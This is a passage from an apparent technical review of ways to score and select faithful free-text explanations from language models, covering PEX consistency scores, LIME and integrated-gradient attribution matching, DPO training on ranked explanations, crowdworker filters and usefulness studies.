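Zhao and Daumé used 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon, half of them genuine and half fake. Telling them apart requires little outside knowledge but gives a model plenty to explain. They tested three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Mistral, Llama-2 and Yi-1.5. The original Llama-2 and Mistral did little better than guessing, so they first fine-tuned each model on labelled reviews. F1 scores on held-out reviews then reached 93% to 94%. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of correct cases that are flagged. Each prompt for an explanation included a sample explanation by GPT-4, and the models usually gave two or three reasons.

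Most explanations scored below zero (85.6% for Mistral, 75.4% for Llama-2 and 61.7% for Yi-1.5). Zhao and Daumé conclude that these explanations are inconsistent and therefore unfaithful.

A score below zero is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. If a model is 99% sure of "deceptive" without an explanation and 98% with one, the explanation scores −0.70 and counts as inconsistent, although the model still strongly favours the same verdict.

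The adjusted scores may also be too low overall. Good reports Turing's result that the expected weight of evidence in favour of the truth is never negative. For the original PEX formula, this means explanations sampled for an answer must score zero or more on average. The adjusted scores averaged less than zero in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, with the lowest average at −6.5. The theorem assumes sampling at a temperature of 1, so other settings could explain part of the discrepancy. But averages this low suggest that the adjusted score measures something different from the original.

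Fine-tuning is a possible cause. It taught the models to give a verdict straight after the review, and 20 passes over at most 1,200 reviews could have made them extremely confident in verdicts given that way. Inserting any text before the verdict, even something irrelevant, might then lower their confidence. A developer could check by scoring a neutral sentence in place of an explanation. If the change in format lowers every score for a review by the same amount, the ranking is unaffected, but the share of explanations scoring below zero is hard to interpret.

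The wording of the prompt can affect the ranking. Zhao and Daumé scored the same explanations with three differently worded prompts and compared the rankings by Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair. The 90% intervals ranged from 0.21–0.33 for the worst match to 0.52–0.60 for the best. They describe this agreement as relatively robust. A correlation of 0.4 means that two prompts order a random pair of explanations the same way 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so a different prompt could often rank a different explanation first.

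Human readers can also judge whether an explanation supports an answer. Ye and Durrett's *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) defines consistency as whether a human reader thinks the prediction follows from the explanation. They found that explanations contradicted the source text more often than they failed to support the prediction. The tasks and models were different, so this result doesn't refute the PEX figures, but a probability ratio may not match human judgments of support.

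### What selection achieved without training

Zhao and Daumé ranked 80 explanations for each training review by adjusted PEX. They did this only to collect training data, so they don't report a separate test of best-of-n selection, but they give the average score of the best of the 80 for four of the six combinations of model and dataset. The table compares these with the average scores of single explanations before and after DPO.

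| Model and reviews | Single, before DPO | Best of 80, before DPO | Single, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TripAdvisor | −5.6 | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| Llama-2, TripAdvisor | −3.9 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Yi-1.5, TripAdvisor | 1.3 | – | 5.1 |
| Mistral, Amazon | −6.5 | −2.8 | −3.7 |
| Llama-2, Amazon | −4.4 | – | −1.8 |
| Yi-1.5, Amazon | −1.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Selection alone raised the score by 2.0 points (Yi-1.5 on Amazon) to 8.3 points (Llama-2 on TripAdvisor). Each point multiplies the odds of the answer by about 2.7. The comparison is rough because the single explanations come from validation reviews, while the best-of-80 figures come from training reviews, and half the samples for those used a higher temperature.

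Few developers would generate 80 explanations for every answer. If the scores for each review follow a bell curve, best-of-16 would give about 73% of the gain from best-of-80, and best-of-4 about 42%. For Llama-2 on TripAdvisor, four samples would then add about 3.5 points.

The best of Mistral's 80 explanations for each review still scored below zero on average on both datasets, so for some reviews, and probably many, none of the 80 had a positive score.

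### Training on the ranked explanations

Zhao and Daumé paired explanations from the top of each ranking with ones from the bottom for DPO training, using up to eight pairs per review. On TripAdvisor, they kept a pair only if one score was above zero and the other below, which left 2,796 to 4,083 pairs per model. On Amazon, many explanations of "deceptive" verdicts had low scores, so they dropped that rule and drew pairs from the top and bottom 5%, which gave them 9,600 pairs per model.

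In DPO's standard form, the loss for a preferred explanation e₊ and a rejected one e₋ is

−log σ( β·log [P_new(e₊) / P_old(e₊)] − β·log [P_new(e₋) / P_old(e₋)] )

P_old is the probability under the frozen copy of the model, and P_new is the probability under the model in training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how far the model in training may move from the frozen copy.

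After training, a single explanation scored between 1.8 and 6.6 points higher than before. Zhao and Daumé report this as an improvement of 43.1% to 292.3%, dividing each gain by the absolute value of the starting score. These percentages are not very informative, because a starting score near zero inflates them. Yi-1.5's gain of 3.8 points from a start of 1.3 is the 292.3% improvement, while Llama-2's larger gain of 6.6 points from −3.9 is only 169%.

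In three of the four combinations of model and dataset with a best-of-80 figure, DPO achieved 76% to 90% of the gain from selection while generating only one explanation per question. In the fourth, Mistral on TripAdvisor, a single explanation after training averaged −0.5, better than the −2.1 for the best of 80 before training. Zhao and Daumé attribute Mistral's negative average to an upper bound set by the sampled explanations. The trained model exceeded that bound, though the two averages come from different sets of reviews.

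In one of their examples, a TripAdvisor reviewer complained about a cramped room and preferred "any Holiday Inn Express", and Mistral classified the review as truthful. Before DPO, its explanation was that the reviewer suggests another hotel, "a practical and often truthful element in a hotel review". Those exact words appear in GPT-4's sample explanation in the prompt, so Mistral seems to have copied the reason. The explanation scored −2.7, and Zhao and Daumé note that the model often associates mentions of other hotels with fake reviews. After DPO, the explanation cited specific details and the reviewer's annoyance, and it scored 2.0. It also misquoted the review, turning a complaint about the room's "view" into one about a "gift". PEX doesn't check facts, so a higher score doesn't rule out such errors.

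### The student–teacher test

A higher PEX score after training for PEX doesn't show that the explanations are more faithful. Zhao and Daumé therefore tested whether the explanations help another model learn to predict the original model's answers. They took the method from *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) by Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The student sees the teacher's explanations during training but not during the test. If explanations reveal how the teacher decides, a student trained with them should match the teacher's answers to new questions more often than one trained without them.

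Here the teacher was a fine-tuned review classifier. The student started as the same kind of model without the fine-tuning and trained on 10 or 20 reviews with the teacher's verdicts. Some students also received explanations from before or after DPO. The table gives the students' F1 scores on test reviews, measured against the teacher's verdicts and averaged over both training sizes.

| Model and reviews | Verdicts only | With explanations before DPO | With explanations after DPO |
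|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TripAdvisor | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2, TripAdvisor | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Yi-1.5, TripAdvisor | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, Amazon | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Llama-2, Amazon | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5, Amazon | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

Explanations generated after DPO scored 1.5 to 9.7 F1 points higher than the earlier ones, and all six differences were statistically significant. Zhao and Daumé describe this as an improvement in faithfulness of up to 9.7%, but the figures are points, not percentages. The DPO explanations also scored higher in all twelve comparisons when the two training sizes were separated, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain.

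The size of the student's gain is less certain. The 9.7-point gain for Yi-1.5 on Amazon is the average of 13.9 points with 10 training reviews and 5.5 with 20. With 10 reviews, the students' scores varied so much between training runs that the 95% intervals before and after DPO overlap. Yi-1.5 on Amazon also had the smallest rise in PEX, 1.8 points, so a larger rise in PEX doesn't reliably bring a larger gain for the student. In the other five combinations of model and dataset, larger rises in PEX mostly went with larger gains for the student.

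Ten more verdicts could help the student nearly as much as explanations did. With 10 TripAdvisor reviews, Mistral's DPO explanations raised the student's F1 from 44.0 to 69.1. With 20 reviews, the student reached 66.9 from verdicts alone and 70.4 with explanations. Zhao and Daumé kept the training sets small because a student with enough verdicts can learn the teacher's behaviour without explanations.

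Explanations from before DPO also helped in five of the six combinations, even though most of these explanations had negative PEX scores. This is further reason to doubt that a negative score means an explanation is useless.

A more basic problem with treating F1 as faithfulness is that the teachers were right about 93% to 94% of the time on held-out reviews, so a student could imitate them well just by getting better at spotting fake reviews. An explanation with sound advice about fake reviews would help, even if the teacher had used some other clue. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found this kind of general information in reading-comprehension tasks. Giving a judge model Llama-3's chain of thought raised the share of Llama-3's answers that the judge predicted exactly by 24.0 points, but it also raised the judge's success at predicting other models' answers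 by 18.2 points on average. Comparing students on the reviews that the teacher got wrong would better separate faithfulness from general help with the task, because knowing the right answer doesn't help to predict the teacher on those reviews.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues also point out that the result depends on the choice of student, so they used several kinds. Zhao and Daumé matched each teacher with a student of the same architecture, and a student with a different architecture might benefit less.

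All the gains in the student–teacher test come from training with DPO. No student learned from the best of n explanations written by a model without that training, so the evidence that selection by PEX makes explanations more faithful is indirect. After DPO, one set of weights also produces the verdict and another the explanation, whereas with selection the same model produces both.

### Explanations that give away the answer

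An explanation can get a high PEX score just by restating the answer. Suppose the model's explanation of its verdict is "This review is deceptive." Adding that sentence to the prompt might raise the odds of "deceptive" from 3:1 to 999:1, for a score of 5.8. The explanation would outscore the one about missing detail, even though it gives no reason for the verdict. The original formula has the same weakness, because a model is much more likely to write that sentence when defending "deceptive" than when defending "truthful".

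The Holiday Inn example suggests that training may exploit this. After DPO, Mistral's explanation opens by stating that the review is truthful, while the earlier version started with its first reason. One example can't show how often this happened or how much it added to the scores. Stating the verdict can't explain the student–teacher results, though, because the student already has the teacher's verdict.

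Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, addressed the same problem in tests where an observer sees the explanation and predicts the model's answer. They call an explanation leaking if the observer can predict the answer from it without the question. Discarding every leaking explanation would not work, since good reasons usually point to an answer. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and 97% on sentence pairs.

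Their method keeps leaking explanations but scores them separately. The observer, a small language model called T5, predicts each answer first from the question alone and then from the question and the explanation. An explanation earns +1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score is

LAS = ½ × (average for leaking explanations + average for non-leaking explanations)

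Suppose 90 explanations out of 100 leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary average is a gain of 17 points, but LAS is only 5 because it weights the two groups equally regardless of size.

On the common-sense questions, the adjustment reversed the order of human and model explanations. Explanations that one type of model wrote after answering let the observer predict 92.3% of the model's answers, slightly more than the 90.1% for human explanations. But the human explanations scored 14.7 on LAS and the model's scored −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. The model's explanations mostly gave away the answer or told the observer what it could already have guessed from the question.

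T5 is an imperfect substitute for a human observer. When three of the researchers acted as observers for 600 examples, their judgements of leakage correlated with T5's at 0.53, and their LAS scores correlated at only 0.29. Leakage can mislead people too. When crowd workers rated the quality of the explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, and LAS didn't predict the ratings.

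LAS averages over many questions, so it can evaluate a scorer but can't rank ten explanations of one answer. A developer could adapt the idea by subtracting part of the log-odds the model gives the answer when it sees the explanation without the review. "This review is deceptive" would lose most of its advantage, because it is just as persuasive without the review. A genuine reason such as "praises everything but describes nothing" would also lose some, because it suggests a fake review even without the text. Hase and colleagues tried a similar penalty in training. It reduced leakage from 86% to 75% for one model, but only one of the four LAS changes they measured for this method was statistically significant.

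### Why consistency is at most necessary

Even without leakage, PEX would not measure faithfulness. The explanation about missing detail scored +1.10, although the lack of detail played no part in the verdict. PEX is high when an argument would persuade the model now, whether or not the model used it earlier.

Zhao and Daumé claim only that consistency is necessary for faithfulness. That requirement is reasonable for the original formula, which measures whether the model would offer the same reasons for either verdict, but it is harder to defend for the adjusted score.

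One difficulty is that the odds without an explanation already reflect everything the model took from the review. If the hotel's name produced the verdict, an explanation that mentions the name adds no evidence. A perfectly rational reader who had already given the name its due weight would not change the odds, so the faithful explanation would score zero.

A bad reason can score even lower. In the invented example, spelling out the argument from the hotel's name made the model less confident, and the only faithful explanation scored −0.69. So a negative adjusted score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, and the finding that 62% to 86% of explanations were inconsistent doesn't mean that at least that many were unfaithful.

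PEX may still be useful for ranking if faithful explanations tend to score higher than unfaithful ones for the same answer. The student–teacher test can't show whether they do, because it evaluates a whole set of explanations at once. To test this directly, researchers could edit the parts of each review cited by its highest-scoring explanation, do the same separately for its lowest-scoring one, and see which edits change the verdict.

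## Ranking by the input words an explanation relies on

PEX measures whether an explanation supports the answer, but not which input words led the model to that answer. Admoni and colleagues estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to each explanation, then prefer the explanation whose influential words best match the answer's. Parcalabescu and Frank had already made this kind of comparison with their measure, CC-SHAP, but it took about four minutes per example. Admoni and colleagues used faster methods to build a much larger collection of scored explanations, the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank.

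### How each input word gets a score

Both of their methods explain a single number L, the log probability that the model writes a text y given an input x. An input word gets a high score if it makes the model more likely to write y. When they score words for the answer, y is the answer; when they score words for an explanation, y is the whole explanation and the prompt also contains the answer.

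Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which finds the scores by removing words at random:

1. Keep a random selection of the input words and replace the rest with a meaningless padding token.
2. Compute the log-probability that the model would still write y.
3. Repeat this many times (500 in the Bank), giving more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original.
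4. Fit the formula L ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing.

The weight wᵢ is the score of word i. A weight of 0.9 means the word's presence multiplies the probability of y by about 2.5. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no such formula that fits well if the model's behaviour is highly non-linear even near the original input.

The other method uses gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. A gradient can miss an important input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the function would return 0 without the input. Their solution, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to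 the real input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in output. With several inputs, the scores add up to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′).

Words aren't numbers, so Admoni and colleagues used Layer Integrated Gradients, which scores each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model (see Captum's tutorial *IMDB TorchText Interpret*). They used the log-probability L as the function F and approximated the integral with a sum over 25 points. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points are enough to bring the sum within 5% of the integral, but how to choose the baseline is still an open question.

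### Comparing the two lists of words

Each method produces one list of word scores for the answer and one for each explanation. Admoni and colleagues rank the words in both lists and compute Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between word i's two ranks. The result is 1 if the lists have the same order, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

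Suppose a model reads the five-word review "Lakeview Grand was absolutely perfect" and answers "deceptive". The table gives invented scores for the answer and two explanations, with ranks in brackets.

| Word | Answer | Hotel-name explanation | Positive-tone explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeview | 0.9 (1) | 4.0 (2) | 0.9 (3) |
| Grand | 0.6 (2) | 4.6 (1) | 0.4 (4) |
| was | 0.0 (5) | 0.2 (5) | 0.1 (5) |
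| absolutely | 0.1 (4) | 0.5 (4) | 3.7 (2) |
| perfect | 0.3 (3) | 0.8 (3) | 5.1 (1) |

For the hotel-name explanation, two words swap places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For the positive-tone explanation, four words are each two places off, so Σd² is 16 and ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. Selection therefore keeps the hotel-name explanation, which was faithful but scored lowest on PEX in the earlier example.

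This scorer has its own limitations. A word's score shows that the model used the word while writing the explanation, not that the explanation gives it as a reason. The explanation "The hotel's name played no part in my verdict" depends heavily on the hotel's name, so it could rank first even if the name did affect the verdict. Word scores also can't represent a reason like missing detail, because no word in the review stands for what the reviewer left out. Captum's documentation page *LLM Attribution Classes* notes that LIME can't score the output token by token, so a long explanation gets a single list of word scores, even if only one of its sentences concerns the hotel's name.

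### How much five explanations differ

The Bank covers two Meta models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, answering 21,445 multiple-choice questions. The questions come from ECQA and CODAH, which test common sense, and from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which test school science. The models wrote five explanations per answer. Admoni and colleagues report totals of over 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations, which count each question once for each model and each attribution method.

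The table shows the average score of the worst, mean and best of five explanations by Llama-3.1-8B. All scores from here on are Spearman correlations multiplied by 100, unless stated otherwise.

| Questions | Method | Worst | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | LIME | 5.07 | 18.47 | 31.76 |
| ECQA | Gradients | 33.79 | 41.70 | 49.11 |
| ARC-Easy | LIME | −1.06 | 12.44 | 25.77 |
| ARC-Easy | Gradients | 38.81 | 46.42 | 53.41 |
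| ARC-Challenge | LIME | −1.82 | 11.48 | 24.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gradients | 37.07 | 44.87 | 52.11 |
| CODAH | LIME | 7.11 | 19.97 | 32.66 |

On ECQA, picking the best of five explanations instead of a random one adds 13.3 points with LIME and 7.4 with gradients. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation among explanations of one answer is about 11 points for LIME and 6 for gradients. Best-of-16 would then score about 39 with LIME and 53 with gradients. Selection could therefore raise the score considerably, but even the selected explanations would agree only moderately with the answer's ranking of input words.

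The difference between the best and worst explanations can be visible in the text. In one ECQA question, Llama-3.2-3B chose "windy", and LIME gave high scores to words such as "sails" and "windy". The model's best explanation (25 points) was that wind fills the sails, while its worst (8 points) focused on "calm seas".

But some of the spread may be noise. LIME relies on 500 random alterations, so a second run on the same explanation would give somewhat different word scores and a different correlation. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant alterations less weight, but they tested it on classifiers, not on the probabilities of whole texts.

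Noise could account for much of the difference between the best explanation and the worst. If 70 tokens, a plausible length for these prompts, were ranked at random, the correlation with the answer's ranking would have a standard deviation of 12 points (100/√69). The LIME figures imply a standard deviation of 11. The gain from choosing the best of five with LIME is also nearly the same, between 12.3 and 13.3 points, for both models on all four question sets, and it would probably vary more if it came mainly from the explanations. LIME does detect something that answers and explanations share, because the average correlation is 18.47 and pure noise would give an average of zero.

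Admoni and colleagues also compared the lists by cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the words with the largest scores. It barely separated the five explanations on ECQA with LIME, where the worst scored 7.70 and the best 8.67 (also multiplied by 100). They prefer Spearman correlation because it spreads the explanations out more. But Spearman correlation gives words with scores near zero, whose order is mostly noise, as much influence as the important ones. The explanations may agree on the few words that matter and differ mainly in the order of the many near-zero words.

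Parcalabescu and Frank found that CC-SHAP varied little between runs, which they explain by saying that the input words contributed about the same amounts even when the explanations differed. Ranking explanations by CC-SHAP would then make little difference. However, they measured the variation in averages over 100 examples, and averaging hides most of the variation between single explanations.

A developer could settle whether the spread in scores is real or noise by rescoring the winners on a few hundred questions with fresh perturbations. Rescoring can expose a winner's curse here because LIME's random errors change with every run, which isn't true of most scorers. The answer's word scores need a new run too, because an error in them could have favoured one explanation over the rest. The spread would be all noise if the winners' score on ECQA fell from 31.76 to about 18.5, and real if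 it stayed near 31.76.

Layer Integrated Gradients involves no random sampling, so the 7.4-point gain can't come from random variation in its scores. But an unsuitable baseline or too few integration steps would cause the same error every time, so rescoring wouldn't reveal it.

Scores were almost the same for right and wrong answers. With LIME, Llama-3.1-8B's explanations on ECQA averaged 18.6 points for right answers and 18.2 for wrong ones. Across both models and all four question sets, the gap ranged from 1.1 points in favour of wrong answers to 0.5 in favour of right ones. This is reasonable for a measure related to faithfulness, since a model can explain a mistake faithfully, but it means that a high score is no reason to trust the answer.

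### Training on the ranked explanations

Admoni and colleagues used the best and worst explanations from each set of five as a training pair for DPO. An early version of their paper, which used only LIME, gives the following scores.

| Model and questions | Single, before DPO | Best of five, before DPO | Single, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ECQA | 18.22 | 31.30 | 20.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 12.01 | 25.72 | 15.01 |
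| Llama-3.2-3B, ECQA | 22.52 | 35.02 | 22.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Easy | 20.72 | 33.14 | 21.53 |

Training raised the larger model's average by two or three points and the smaller model's by less than one. These gains were between 1% and 22% of what selecting the best of five would have added. In most of Zhao and Daumé's experiments, DPO achieved over three quarters of the gain from selection.

Noise would explain the difference, because a model can't learn to write explanations that LIME overrates by chance. Another possible cause is the DPO setting β. Zhao and Daumé set it to 0.1, while Admoni and colleagues used values from 5.1 to 8.8, which keep the trained model much closer to the original.

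The modest gains carry over to new questions. After training on ECQA or ARC-Easy, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.8 to 2.3 points higher on CODAH and ARC-Challenge, about as much as it gained on the questions it trained for. The model must have learned something general about writing explanations, which might be a better choice of reasons or only a habit such as quoting more of the question.

In the version published in 2026, Admoni and colleagues report that DPO improved the scores without reducing accuracy, and that ordinary fine-tuning on the best explanations alone didn't produce comparable gains. They also tried Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on ECQA, where the scores show no clear improvement. The worst-of-five score rose only from 10.83 to 10.87 and the best from 36.98 to 37.02, while the median fell from 24.16 to 23.24. They nevertheless read these results as the same pattern of improvement.

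If the original model answers and the trained one explains, Admoni and colleagues acknowledge that the result is only approximate self-consistency.

### When attribution methods disagree

If an explanation relies on the same words as the answer, two sound methods of finding those words should both detect this. Admoni and colleagues tested this by training models on gradient-based rankings and scoring them with LIME. The average LIME scores changed by between −0.5 and +0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Training on LIME rankings didn't reliably improve the gradient scores either. The two methods ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time. That is the rate expected by chance, and their agreement on the top three was no better.

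This makes it hard to justify calling the winner faithful. Suppose the two scores are related only because both track faithfulness. Their correlation with each other is then the product of their correlations with faithfulness. If each of those were 0.5, the product would be 0.25, and the methods would pick the same winner nearly 30% of the time. Agreement of about 20% implies a product near zero, so at least one of the scores would be almost useless for identifying the most faithful explanation of an answer, though we can't tell which score from this result.

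Part of the disagreement may arise because Admoni and colleagues ran LIME and the gradient method on different software versions of the models. Llama-3.1-8B got 71.1% of ECQA questions right in the LIME runs and 66.5% in the gradient runs, so some answers differed between the runs, and their explanations would differ too. The methods can only pick the same best explanation when they score the same texts. But the software difference can't explain why training on one method's rankings failed to raise the other's scores.

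Admoni and colleagues conclude that the methods capture different notions of what it means for a word to matter. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Their function returns the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, each with a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline and so only it affects the result. LIME would score the inputs equally, because removing either one reduces the result to zero. Shapley values, the basis of CC-SHAP, also split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them with integrated gradients and describe the choice between the two results as somewhat subjective.

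If Admoni and colleagues are right, a developer can say that, by LIME's estimate, the winning explanation and the answer rely on similar input words, but not that this explanation is the most faithful of the five. Comparing the methods by deleting the words each ranks highest and checking whether the answer changes would favour LIME, because LIME itself does something similar. Sundararajan and colleagues also found that such tests can't separate a bad attribution from a model's odd reaction to an unnatural input.

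### The cost of scoring

Attribution takes far more computation than writing the explanation. LIME evaluates the model 500 times for each text it scores. Ranking five explanations requires running LIME six times, once for the answer and once for each explanation, for a total of 3,000 model evaluations. Best-of-16 would take 8,500. The gradient method computes 25 gradients per text, and each takes roughly as much work as three ordinary evaluations, so ranking five explanations takes the equivalent of about 450 evaluations. It also requires access to the model's weights, whereas LIME requires only the model's probabilities.

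In the early version of their paper, Admoni and colleagues reported that LIME took about a minute per example. They scored 23,290 answers with five explanations each, which required more than 139,000 LIME runs, or six per answer, and took hundreds of hours on graphics processors. These totals suggest that the minute covers all six runs, so best-of-16 would take nearly three minutes, and few users would wait that long for an explanation.

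### What the discarded explanations contain

When LIME selects the explanation, a user who asks about "windy" sees the one about wind filling the sails. The user doesn't see that the model also explained the same answer by citing calm seas.

Discarding the other explanations removes useful evidence. When five explanations of one answer give several different reasons, the reason a user sees depends partly on chance, and a careful reader would trust each of them less. Shown alone, the top-ranked explanation looks like the model's settled account. Readers can't detect the disagreement from its style, because nearly all of these explanations read well. Three graduate students rated 80 of them for plausibility, with averages of 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 after DPO.

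Explanations that give different reasons can also each be partly right. If the verdict on the hotel review depended on both the hotel's name and the word "perfect", one explanation might mention only the name and another only the word. A reader who saw only the first would assume that the word didn't matter. Choosing one explanation doesn't combine them, so the discarded ones may contain causes that the chosen one leaves out.

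A developer could group the samples by the reason they give and show the selected explanation with a note such as "two of five explanations gave this reason". The count wouldn't measure faithfulness, but readers could use it to judge how stable the explanation is. The five samples already exist, so the only extra step is sorting them, which a second model could do.

Selection can also mislead someone who judges the model itself by its explanations. With LIME on ECQA, an auditor who saw only the selected explanations would measure an average score of 31.76, while the model's typical explanation scores 18.47. Someone who then used the model without selection would get explanations that match its answers much less closely than the auditor would expect.

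## Ranking by human judgement and by reward models

Unlike PEX and word scores, people and reward models can rank explanations from the text alone, but neither has access to how the language model reached its answer.

### A filter trained on crowdworkers' verdicts

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, had GPT-3 explain the answers to common-sense questions and to questions about sentence pairs like the one about the joyous horses. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 examples with explanations the researchers had written, then a new question with its correct answer. GPT-3 generated five explanations per question, one by always taking the most likely token and four by sampling. Three crowdworkers judged each explanation, and it counted as acceptable only if all three approved.

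Sampled explanations were worse on average, but generating several made it more likely that at least one was good. On the common-sense questions, 46.3% of the most-likely-token explanations were acceptable and only 25.1% of the sampled ones, yet 79.5% of questions had at least one acceptable explanation among the five. For sentence pairs, the figures were 31.5%, 11.3% and 51.2%. The figures for five explanations are somewhat inflated because crowdworkers agreed only moderately with each other, and each additional explanation was another chance for three people to happen to approve of a mediocre one.

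To choose among the five, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a filter on about 4,500 labelled explanations per task. The filter, a language model called T0 with three billion parameters, takes the question, answer and explanation and estimates the probability that people would accept the explanation. The table gives the share of 250 test questions for which the chosen explanation was acceptable.

| Choice among the five | Common-sense questions | Sentence pairs |
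|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Most probable according to GPT-3 | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter given only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Filter given question, answer and explanation | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Perfect | 82.0% | 52.4% |

GPT-3's most probable explanation was nearly always the one it had written without sampling, so the second row is roughly what a user would see without selection. The filter improved on that row by 7.9 and 6.7 points, between a quarter and a third of the gain a perfect choice would have given. When a new group rated the sentence-pair explanations, the filter's choice was still acceptable 35.0% of the time, so the filter had not simply learned the tastes of particular crowdworkers.

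The filter that had no access to the question still achieved more than half of the full filter's advantage over a random choice, so much of what leads people to accept or reject an explanation must be detectable from the explanation alone. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest grammar and factual accuracy as likely factors.

The filter picked a different explanation from the unsampled one for 156 of the common-sense questions and 91 of the sentence pairs. Crowdworkers rated both explanations on several attributes, and the table gives the average ratings on a scale from −1 to 1.

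| Attribute | Common sense, unsampled | Common sense, filtered | Sentence pairs, unsampled | Sentence pairs, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds new information | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Supports the answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Acceptable overall | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Factually true | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Grammatical | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The filter mostly replaced explanations that repeated the question with ones that gave a reason. On the common-sense questions, factual accuracy fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Readers still preferred the filtered explanation to a human-written one from the ECQA dataset 70.1% of the time, compared with 45.7% for GPT-3's unsampled explanation. For sentence pairs, the preference for GPT-3's explanations over human-written ones hardly changed (40.7% to 43.2%).

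None of this concerns faithfulness, because the researchers gave GPT-3 the answers it explained. When GPT-3 chose the answers itself, it got 50.8% of the common-sense questions and 46% of the sentence pairs right. About half the explanations therefore defended an answer that GPT-3 would not have given, so it had no reasoning behind that answer to report. Crowdworkers accepted these explanations just as readily as the others. On the common-sense questions, acceptability averaged 0.5 whether or not GPT-3 had the answer right, and on sentence pairs it was slightly higher when GPT-3 had it wrong (0.1 against −0.1). Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that the explanations were not faithful enough for real-world use.

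### Whether explanations help people answer

People may approve of an explanation that doesn't help them. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, measured the help directly. Five crowdworkers answered a question, read a model's explanation and then answered again, and the majority's answers determined the category:

- **Useful:** wrong before the explanation and right after it.
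- **Not useful:** wrong after the explanation, whatever the first answer was.
- **Unsure:** right both times, so the explanation may have made no difference.

The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. On StrategyQA, 20.3% of GPT-3's explanations were classed as useful, 25.8% as not useful and 53.9% as unsure. On OpenBookQA, 16.1% were classed as useful, 54.2% as not useful and 29.7% as unsure.

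Joshi and colleagues call these results far from satisfactory, but the definition keeps the useful share low because an explanation can't correct an answer that is already right. People already knew the answer to more than half of the StrategyQA questions. Among the questions people first got wrong, GPT-3's explanations corrected at least 44% on StrategyQA and at least 23% on OpenBookQA. The exact shares are higher if some of the "not useful" explanations misled people who had started with the right answer.

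An explanation can help people without being true. One explanation that Joshi and colleagues list as useful addresses whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It dates the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s, about 250 years too early, and gives Capone's birth year as 1888. The reader can still conclude that he lived after it began, and so reach the right answer, "yes".

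Usefulness is also measured against the correct answer rather than the model's answer. If a model answers wrongly and faithfully explains its mistake, a reader who is convinced will also answer wrongly, and the explanation will be scored as not useful. Ranking by usefulness would then favour an explanation that argues for a different answer from the model's own. A developer would also need to know the correct answers in advance to score the explanations.

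On StrategyQA, the most accurate of the three models also produced the most explanations that were not useful (44.1%). This was T5-Large, a smaller model fine-tuned on the task, which reached 67% accuracy against GPT-3's 60%. Joshi and colleagues then trained a model using an automatic reward score based on whether an explanation helps a language model answer related questions. The improvement was small, with crowdworkers finding 2% more useful explanations and 4% fewer misleading ones.

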